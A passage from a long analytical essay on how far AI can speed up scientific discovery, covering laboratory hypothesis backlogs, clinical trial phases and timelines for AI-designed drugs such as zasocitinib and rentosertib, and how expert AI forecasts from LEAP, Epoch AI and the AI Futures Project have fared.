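Those two days didn't replace the team's years of work, much of which went into proving the hypothesis. Google's assurance rules out a leak of the unpublished result, but the agent may still have found pieces of the answer in work that Penadés's group and others had already published.

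One success is also weak evidence of how often Co-Scientist is right, particularly since its developer chose which result to publicize. Researchers could measure this by giving it, say, 50 problems that laboratories have solved but not yet published, and counting how often it ranks the right explanation first. If it did so half the time, many laboratories could save years, but if it did so only once, they would still have to test most of its suggestions, and more suggestions would mainly add to the backlog of experiments.

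### Longer queues for the laboratory

Some evidence suggests that the queue is already growing. In September 2026, researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study of how scientists use AI. It draws on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of scientists. Hall puts the number surveyed at 637, and Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, adds that they work in the United States and Britain.

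The scientists said AI saves them just under seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. In a 40-hour week, this would mean doing the same work in about 33 hours, or 1.2 times as fast. Their other answers suggest why discovery might not speed up by as much:

| Survey answer | Share of scientists |
|---|---|
| Main bottleneck has moved to a later stage in the past two years | 44% |
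| Backlog of untested hypotheses has grown | 41% |
| More than a tenth of the time saved goes on checking AI's output | 89% of those who save time |
| More than a quarter of the time saved goes on checking | 46% of those who save time |
| AI encourages safer projects in their own work | About half |

Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, gave Hall the 89 percent figure, while Gamble reports 88 percent. The difference doesn't matter. It is unclear whether the seven hours saved already allow for checking. If they don't, someone who spends a quarter of that time checking gains a little over five hours.

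Scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the largest share of their saved time on checking, which in those fields can mean doing an experiment.

The answers fit the gradual view's prediction that faster thinking will leave laboratories with more ideas than they can test. But Gamble also reports that only about a quarter of the scientists, and closer to a third even in the physical sciences and engineering, said physical experiments or data collection were holding them back. Other problems evidently slow many scientists down more, and AI may help with some of those.

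A growing backlog isn't necessarily a bad sign. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a year will probably do better picking them from a list of 100 than from a list of 20, provided it can tell which ones are good. But the backlog could consist mostly of bad ideas that sound plausible. Codreanu told Gamble that the study didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering.

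Self-reports have other weaknesses. People may misjudge how much time AI saves them, or misremember how many untested ideas they had two years ago. The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted people who use AI more than most. Many laboratories already had more ideas than they could test before AI, so some backlogs might have grown without it.

Records of how scientists use AI don't depend on their memory. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT, in *Science at the Frontier*. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. After about a third of their requests, scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its answer. This supports the survey's finding that people spend a good deal of time on AI's output. However, these scientists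 had signed up for a special research plan and may not be typical either.

In the same study, 98 percent of the scientists who answered a survey expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field, most often because it would complete research tasks faster. Their answers don't distinguish between a 10 percent increase and a tenfold one. Laboratory records could provide better evidence. If laboratories recorded how many hypotheses they tested each month and how many held up, researchers could compare the numbers before and after a laboratory started using AI and see whether the extra ideas led to extra findings.

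## Human trials, approval and use

Most drugs that work on cells in a laboratory don't work in people, which makes medicine the hardest test for forecasts of rapid acceleration. Researchers can't test a thousand drugs at once on people as they can on cells, they can't expose volunteers to risks they would take with cells, and some effects take years to appear. Amodei's forecast is largely about medicine, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse can leave it out of the century of progress they forecast.

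### The three phases

Companies normally test a new drug in three phases, then ask a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve it. The sizes and durations below are the FDA's, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The pass rates for phases 1 and 2 come from *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization*, and the rate for phase 3 comes from Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*.

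| Phase | Main question | People | Duration | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | 52% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 29% |
| 3 | Does it beat the alternative, and is it safe in larger numbers? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 58% |

Multiplying the three rates gives an overall success rate of about 9 percent. Other sources give different rates, especially for phase 3, which the FDA puts at only 25 to 30 percent. Epoch AI uses about 50 percent for every phase, which would mean that one drug in eight passes all three. By all of these estimates, most drugs that enter trials fail.

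Epoch AI puts the typical time for trials and approval at eight years. Cancer drugs take longer; *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the three trial phases.

### Waiting for results, patients and regulators

Some of that time is biological, because patients have to take a drug long enough to show whether it helps. In psoriasis, a skin disease, doctors can see a clear difference after 16 weeks. A trial in osteoporosis, which weakens bones, takes years because researchers have to wait for enough patients to have fractures.

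Recruiting patients for a trial can take longer than treating them. Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, entered phase 3 in September 2026. About 320 patients will each take the drug or a placebo for one year, but the main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial's registry entry. About two of those three years must therefore go on recruitment, analysis and other work. Generate Biomedicines dosed the first patient in its phase 3 asthma trials in January 2026 and expects to finish recruiting in the first half of 2028. Money and better organisation could shorten such delays, except for rare diseases.

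Regulators add time before and after clinical trials. In the United States, a company usually has to apply to the FDA and an ethics board before phase 1 can begin. After phase 3, the FDA reviews the results. In September 2026 it began reviewing zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, under a faster procedure called priority review. *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (pharmaphorum, 2026) puts the decision in mid-March 2027, about six months later. Regulators also influence how long the trials take, because they decide what evidence to accept.

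Researchers identified zasocitinib in 2020, so a decision in 2027 would come about seven years later. Even one after another, three 16-week trials would take less than a year, so waiting for skin to clear can explain only a small part of the seven years. Regulators also want to know what happens to people who take a pill for much longer than 16 weeks.

### Would better drugs get through faster?

Epoch AI argues that if trials and approval take eight years, the drugs that regulators approve by 2030 were already in the pipeline in 2025, and a drug that AI discovers in 2026 will reach patients around 2034. Epoch AI says this argument assumes today's rules, and it applies only to 2030. In the longer run, Epoch AI sees plenty of room for AI to help, citing a study that found a median of 28 years between the start of research on a new drug target and the first human trial.

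Eight-year trials would be a serious problem for Amodei's ten-year forecast. Only drugs discovered in the first two years would reach patients before the decade ended, and there would be no time to learn from a failed trial and try again.

He replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether it does more good than harm. A drug that worked very well would need a smaller trial and could qualify for faster approval. He thinks a drug could get through in about a year, which would leave time for "a few tries".

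The statistics support him on size. For a trial that compares two groups, a common rule of thumb is

people per group ≈ 16 × (spread ÷ effect)²

If a treatment's effect is half the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients differ from one another anyway, a trial needs 64 people in each group to have about an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the effect is a tenth of the standard deviation, each group needs 1,600 people for the same chance.

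A larger effect doesn't make rare side effects easier to find, though. If a drug harms one person in 1,000, a company has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. The formula also leaves out how long each person has to take the drug before the effect appears.

Amodei's main example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine in March 2020, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use nine months later and fully approved it in January 2022. The vaccines were highly effective. In the trial of the similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech, 162 people in the placebo group fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 8 in the vaccine group.

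The vaccines show that trials can go several times as fast as usual, but their large effect was only one reason. The virus was spreading so quickly that 170 people in the trial caught it within months, and even then the companies needed more than 43,000 volunteers. Companies also overlapped the phases, and governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew the results. Amodei thinks the vaccines should arguably have been approved in about two months. To do that, regulators would have had to drop the FDA's requirement for a median of two months of safety data after the last dose.

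Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded a project to make clinical trials faster and cheaper, argues that Amodei confuses how likely a drug is to work with how long it takes to find out. Researchers test osteoporosis drugs, for example, on rats without ovaries, which lose bone much as women do after menopause. Results in these rats predict human results so well that 83.7 percent of the drugs' phase 3 trials succeed. Yet these trials typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion, because fractures are rare and unpredictable. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

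This is good evidence that confidence in a drug doesn't shorten its trial, but weaker evidence against Amodei's point about effects, because a drug can be almost certain to work and still work only moderately. Suppose 1 in 100 untreated patients breaks a hip each year, and a trial has 1,000 people in each group. If the drug prevents 40 percent of these fractures, about ten people in the untreated group and six in the treated group will break a hip within a year. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that big almost half the time. If the drug prevents all of the fractures, the result will be about ten to none, which chance would produce about once in 500 trials. A nearly perfect drug could therefore pass a much smaller and shorter trial, although its advantage would be smaller against existing drugs than against a placebo.

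Even a perfect drug against ageing would be slow to test. Suppose a pill stopped people from ageing at 50, when about 4 in 1,000 die each year. The risk of death roughly doubles every eight years, so in the first year the treated and untreated groups would have almost the same number of deaths. After eight years, the difference would still be only about 4 deaths a year per 1,000 people. Amodei recognises this problem and suggests that the most important need may be a reliable biological marker of ageing that researchers could measure much sooner.

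### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports a count, presented at a cancer conference that year, of 117 AI-enabled treatments from 63 companies that had entered human trials. Sixty of them had completed phase 1. Such counts depend on how "AI-enabled" is defined, because AI may have picked the protein to target, designed the molecule or done only part of either job.

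A 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, summarised in *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, found that 21 of 24 AI-designed drugs had succeeded in phase 1 trials, far above the usual rate. In phase 2, 4 of 10 had succeeded, which is about normal.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. But critics question even the phase 1 advantage, since most of these projects used familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. The sample is also small, and four successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 17 to 69 percent.

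Even if the advantage in phase 1 is real, its effect would be limited. If the phase 1 pass rate rose from 52 to 87.5 percent and later pass rates stayed the same, a drug's chance of getting through all three phases would rise from about 9 to 15 percent.

The results since then have been mixed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, warns that the phase 1 advantage may not last in later trials. She also reports that a drug from Verge Genomics for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, failed to get past an early trial. Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. But three candidates have reached phase 3 or gone beyond it:

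| Drug | Condition | Stage in November 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | FDA review | Decision in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib | Lung scarring | Phase 3, about 320 people | Results around October 2029 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Two phase 3 trials, 786 people planned for each | Results in late 2028 or early 2029 |

Rentosertib is the clearest test of AI in drug discovery, because Insilico Medicine used generative AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. Its phase 2a trial gave 71 patients in China with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on the placebo. This is encouraging, since the disease normally makes breathing steadily worse, but each group had fewer than 20 people, so the phase 3 trial will be much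 more informative.

Zasocitinib has far stronger results but is less clearly a case of AI discovery. Nimbus Therapeutics found it by combining physics simulations with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds against TYK2, a protein that was already a known drug target. Nimbus's head of research says "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". The phase 3 studies included nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). In the two main trials, 69 to 71 percent of psoriasis patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent of those on a placebo.

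Another phase 3 trial compared Takeda's pill, zasocitinib, with deucravacitinib, an existing drug that blocks the same protein. Stein Gold (2026), in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, reports that 36.5 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, against 13.9 percent on deucravacitinib. Computation seems to have helped find a better molecule for a target that people had already chosen, which fits the explanation for the 2024 results.

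The safety results are less clear. Takeda calls zasocitinib generally well tolerated, but 3.0 percent of patients on it had serious adverse events by week 16, compared with 1.5 percent on apremilast, an older pill, and under 1 percent on a placebo. FDA approval in 2027 would still be consistent with Epoch AI's argument, because the drug was in trials well before 2025.

### Discovery in a week

Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test and approve. The table shows what would happen if AI cut discovery to a week, first with today's trials and then with faster ones. The split of the eight years and the time saved by reform are illustrative.

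| Stage | Today | Discovery in a week | Faster trials as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4 years | 1 week | 1 week |
| Phase 1, including permission | 1 year | 1 year | 6 months |
| Phase 2 | 2 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| Phase 3 | 3 years | 3 years | 18 months |
| Gaps between trials | 1 year | 1 year | None |
| Review | 1 year | 1 year | 6 months |
| Total | 12 years | About 8 years | About 3.5 years |

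Discovery is about 200 times as fast in the second column, but the drug arrives only 1.5 times as fast. Rentosertib's history looks similar so far. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, the work before human trials took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years, and phase 1 began in 2021. One of the lead investigators expects approval three to four years after phase 3 starts, or around 2030, if all goes well. By then the drug would have spent eight or nine years in trials and review.

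Several reforms could produce savings like those in the last column. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee has approved them and the company has notified the regulator. Teslo says this gets drugs to the first patients about twice as fast as in the United States, though her figure comes from informal interviews. Companies could close the gaps between trials by preparing each one while the previous one is still running, as they did with the COVID-19 vaccines. They could also shorten phases 2 and 3 by using AI to find suitable patients sooner.

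In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants regulators to set standards now for accepting AI predictions of toxicity and dose. He also suggests replacing some placebo groups with synthetic ones built from existing data, so that trials need fewer volunteers. In February 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the approval pipeline would otherwise get "jammed up" with new drugs. He is probably right if AI succeeds at discovery. Ten times as many candidates would need ten times as many volunteers, unless the drugs worked so well that each trial could be smaller.

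Faster trials also allow more attempts. A decade has room for one eight-year cycle but almost three 3.5-year cycles. Teslo thinks small early trials matter most here, because AI needs data from people to get better at designing drugs, while large trials mainly confirm what researchers already suspect.

For slow diseases, surrogate endpoints would save the most time. These are early signs that stand in for the outcome patients care about, such as bone density instead of fractures. They also attract private investment. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that blood cancers, for which the FDA usually accepts surrogate endpoints, drew more than twice as much private investment as solid tumours, for which it accepts them about half the time.

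A new surrogate takes a long time to establish. The effort to get bone density accepted as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials took 12 years, which Teslo blames on scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process, not a lack of scientific ability. AI could help with the data, but caution about surrogates is reasonable. In a trial published in 1990, fluoride raised spinal bone density by about a third without significantly reducing spinal fractures, and the women who took it broke more bones elsewhere.

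Once a drug is approved, getting it into use may be easier than it is for many other technologies. Amodei argues that medicine has an unusually good record of adoption, and Stein Gold already considers pills like zasocitinib a first choice for patients when creams aren't enough. Amodei is more worried about poorer countries, where he doesn't expect markets to deliver new cures without help from philanthropists and others.

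## What expert panels expect, and how earlier forecasts have fared

Trials of AI-designed drugs will take years to produce results, and many of the larger questions about AI and science will take longer to answer. Until then, people can ask experts what they expect and check how accurate earlier forecasts have been.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has surveyed experts about once a month since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three surveys. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also puts the same questions to about 1,400 members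 of the public and 60 superforecasters, most of whom ranked in the top 2 percent of a large forecasting tournament.

An expert's profession made little difference to their forecasts. The groups' forecasts differed only slightly more often than would be expected by chance, even though economists have a reputation for doubting AI and company staff for believing in it. Individual experts disagreed much more than the groups did. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

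### Three scenarios for 2030

One question describes three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. These are the parts about research and software:

| Scenario | Research | Freelance software jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI writes good literature reviews but rarely finds new, workable solutions to hard problems. Breakthroughs come almost entirely from laboratories run by people. | AI can do about half of those that take a person a day |
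| Moderate | Automated laboratories with human assistants quickly improve things like solar cells and fusion reactor parts, without revolutionising them. | AI can do almost all of those that take up to five days |
| Rapid | AI researchers cut years of work to days, weeks or months and create, for example, cancer cures tailored to a patient. | No human freelancer can outperform AI |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anybody uses it. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than one.

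In mathematics, AI has already gone well past the slow scenario, but most laboratory breakthroughs still come from teams led by people. Because the scenarios also cover novels, songs and household robots, a panelist's choice of scenario is only a rough guide to what that person expects for science.

One critic complained that even the slow scenario involves a lot of progress and that panelists had no slower option. One of the researchers replied that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Panelists who picked the same scenario may therefore have had quite different ideas of how much AI would improve.

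### The 23 percent figure

In the survey, experts estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The institute originally reported their average answers, 23 percent for the rapid scenario and 28 percent for the slow one, as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves.

The answer to that question is a predicted share of votes. Suppose one panelist is sure that progress will be mixed and that 23 percent of the panel will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23 percent chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will call it rapid, and a 77 percent chance that nobody will. Both could reasonably answer 23 percent, even though the first thinks the rapid scenario has almost no chance of winning the vote and the second thinks it has a 23 percent chance.

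The institute asked in this way because it can count votes in 2030 and reward panelists whose predictions were accurate, whereas nobody can measure objectively whether progress was "rapid".

Soon after the results appeared in November 2025, readers pointed out that the summary had left out the words "best match" and had presented shares of votes as probabilities. The missing words matter because panelists had to choose one of three scenarios even if none fitted well. The institute accepted both points and by early December had changed its wording to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

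Even after the correction, the answers show that most of the experts expected the rapid scenario to be a minority view in 2030. The middle half of the answers fell between 10 and 30 percent.

### What panelists said in spring 2026

The panel's expectations had risen by the eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares panelists' forecasts of AI's impact on society by 2040 with those they first gave nine months earlier. Panelists rated the impact on a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed.

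The survey also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job, on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. Such AI could probably do most desk research. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. Multiplying each of these by the 80 percent gives an overall chance of very roughly 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050.

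A shorter-range question was about METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. At the start of the survey, the best model could do 90-minute tasks with 80 percent success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

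Superforecasters had been slightly more cautious than experts in 2025, but on some questions they now expected faster progress than the experts did. For example, they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

The reasons panelists gave in writing in 2025 help explain why they disagree. One thought heavy investment and competition for talent guaranteed that AI would be at least as important a technology as credit cards, and that it might come to rival the printing press. Another was torn between thinking that AI is overhyped and will run out of decent training data, and thinking that people are deluded to believe only living things can be intelligent.

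Panelists in the second survey named obstacles to wider use that supporters of the gradual view would recognise. These included unreliable output, a shortage of good specialist data, old regulations, the work of redesigning organisations around AI, and robots that can't yet do enough, none of which is mainly about how well AI can reason.

### Forecasts with a fixed date

The fairest forecasts to check are those with a date that has passed, because they could have been wrong in either direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025:

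| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
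| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks, but they underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern. They weren't typical, though, since they joined the survey mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Expecting such machines that early doesn't seem to have helped, since forecasters who gave later dates did about equally well.

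LEAP's experts made more cautious forecasts, and AI met them sooner. In the summer of 2025, when the best score on FrontierMath was 19 percent, the median expert expected 75 percent by the end of 2030. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had reached 94 percent by September 2026. In late 2025, the median expert expected AI to solve 33 percent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

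The programming result is less impressive than it looks. According to a reader's comment, the test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33 percent meant solving five, and earlier models had together already solved three. The FrontierMath result is much stronger evidence because that benchmark contains hundreds of problems.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on LEAP's panel, has an explanation for his own low forecasts. He had treated a rise from 10 to 12 percent as the equivalent of a rise from 2 to 4 percent, when he should have compared it with a rise from 10 to 20. Suppose a score goes from 2.5 to 5 percent in a year. Someone who expects another 2.5 points each year will predict 10 percent two years later, but if the score keeps doubling, it will be 20 percent. (It can't go on doubling as it nears 100.)

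Epoch AI's curve extrapolation had pointed to 2027 for FrontierMath. It was off by months, while the median LEAP expert was off by years. This is good evidence for extrapolation where a benchmark exists.

Although forecasters have underestimated some developments, most expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd says they were right. The absence of large effects so far is compatible with both the gradual and the rapid view.

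### The Millennium Prize forecast

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts on questions about science in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81 percent, and another quarter put it below 30 percent.

It happened in September 2026, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and again in November with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The early date was a surprise, though it doesn't prove the 60 percent forecast wrong. If the chance had been the same every year, 60 percent by 2040 would have meant only about 6 percent in the first year. Todd himself had given it a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

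Other forecasts were further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Epoch AI came closer in 2025 when it called substantial proofs by AI plausible before 2030, but "plausible" is too vague to score for accuracy.

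Long-range forecasts like these are bound to look too slow at first. If experts expect an event by 2040 and it happens in 2026, the error is clear right away, but if they were too optimistic, nobody can be sure until 2040. The long-range forecasts that have already come true will therefore mostly be underestimates of progress, even if the experts were too optimistic about just as many other things. The underestimates on FrontierMath, revenue and METR's time horizon are better evidence that progress beat expectations, because those questions had nearer dates.

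Even so, these results aren't independent evidence. A general improvement in models' reasoning would raise scores in both mathematics and programming, and probably revenue too, so a forecaster who underestimated that improvement would have been wrong on all of these questions.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes its forecasts often enough that outsiders can track changes. When the scenario appeared in April 2025, Eli Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of the AI coder it describes was 2030.

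The milestones have changed over time, so the dates are only partly comparable. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a later milestone, at which a company would rather have AI alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
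|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The later dates in December came from a new model of AI progress. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before then.

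By April, coding agents had improved faster than the AI Futures Project expected. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Daniel Kokotajlo changed two assumptions about the time horizon that METR measures. He now thought it was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and that an automated coder would need a time horizon of one year instead of three. If the doubling time stays constant, the first change cuts the time needed for any given amount of growth by 27 percent. The second removes about 1.6 doublings, which saves about six more months.

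The largest change came in November, after METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

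The same assumption mattered in both directions. In December, the group lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, and METR's figures suggest that cut went too far. But METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace plausible. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors. The November dates are therefore less well supported than their precision suggests.

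They are also far from what LEAP's experts expected six months earlier, which was very roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. Some of those experts have probably changed their forecasts, because the survey came before the autumn's results in mathematics.

None of these milestones has come due, but some of the smaller predictions in *AI 2027* have. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. At that speed, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July they had raised the figure to about 75 percent, and in August the group put it at 70 to 90 percent. So the scenario overestimated the speed of progress, but by less than many readers would have guessed in 2025. It underestimated revenue,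 with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

These forecasts are all about AI and the companies that make it. They are a reason to take early dates for AI that can do science more seriously, but someone who accepts all of them could still expect drug trials to take eight years.

### Laboratories and medicine

Few forecasts about laboratory science or medicine have come due. The best known is the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as missed. That prediction was about everyday hospital work rather than discovery, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect long delays in such work.

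By September 2026, the ledger had settled five predictions and counted only one as correct, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These predictions are a poor sample of what experts thought, because the site deliberately picks the "loudest" ones, such as Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Under a strict deadline, a prediction that came true six months late also counts the same as one that never came true. Todd judges the heads of AI companies much more favorably. He thinks anyone who took what they expected within six months and allowed 6 to 18 months for it would have done quite well. But he also chose his examples, and he had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030.

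In biology, the median forecaster in the 2025 survey gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high that year, and the company did. The forecast turned out too low, though events with a 30 percent chance happen fairly often. Many forecasters hadn't expected models to give much useful help to people with only basic training. The higher rating is evidence that AI has more practical knowledge of biology than they thought, but it doesn't measure how fast anyone can run experiments.

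LEAP's first medical forecast can be checked at the end of 2027. It predicts what share of sales of newly approved American drugs will come from those discovered with AI methods available after 2022. The midpoint of the experts' pooled forecasts is 2.5 percent for 2027, 6 percent for 2030 and 23 percent for 2040.

The share in 2027 may well be zero. Zasocitinib, which dates from 2020, probably won't count, and drugs discovered since 2022 would normally still be in trials. A zero would mostly reflect how long trials take today. The forecast for 2040 is a much better test of whether AI can find drugs good enough to get through trials faster, and experts disagree widely about it. A quarter expect AI-discovered drugs to bring in at least half of the sales, and another quarter expect a tenth or less.
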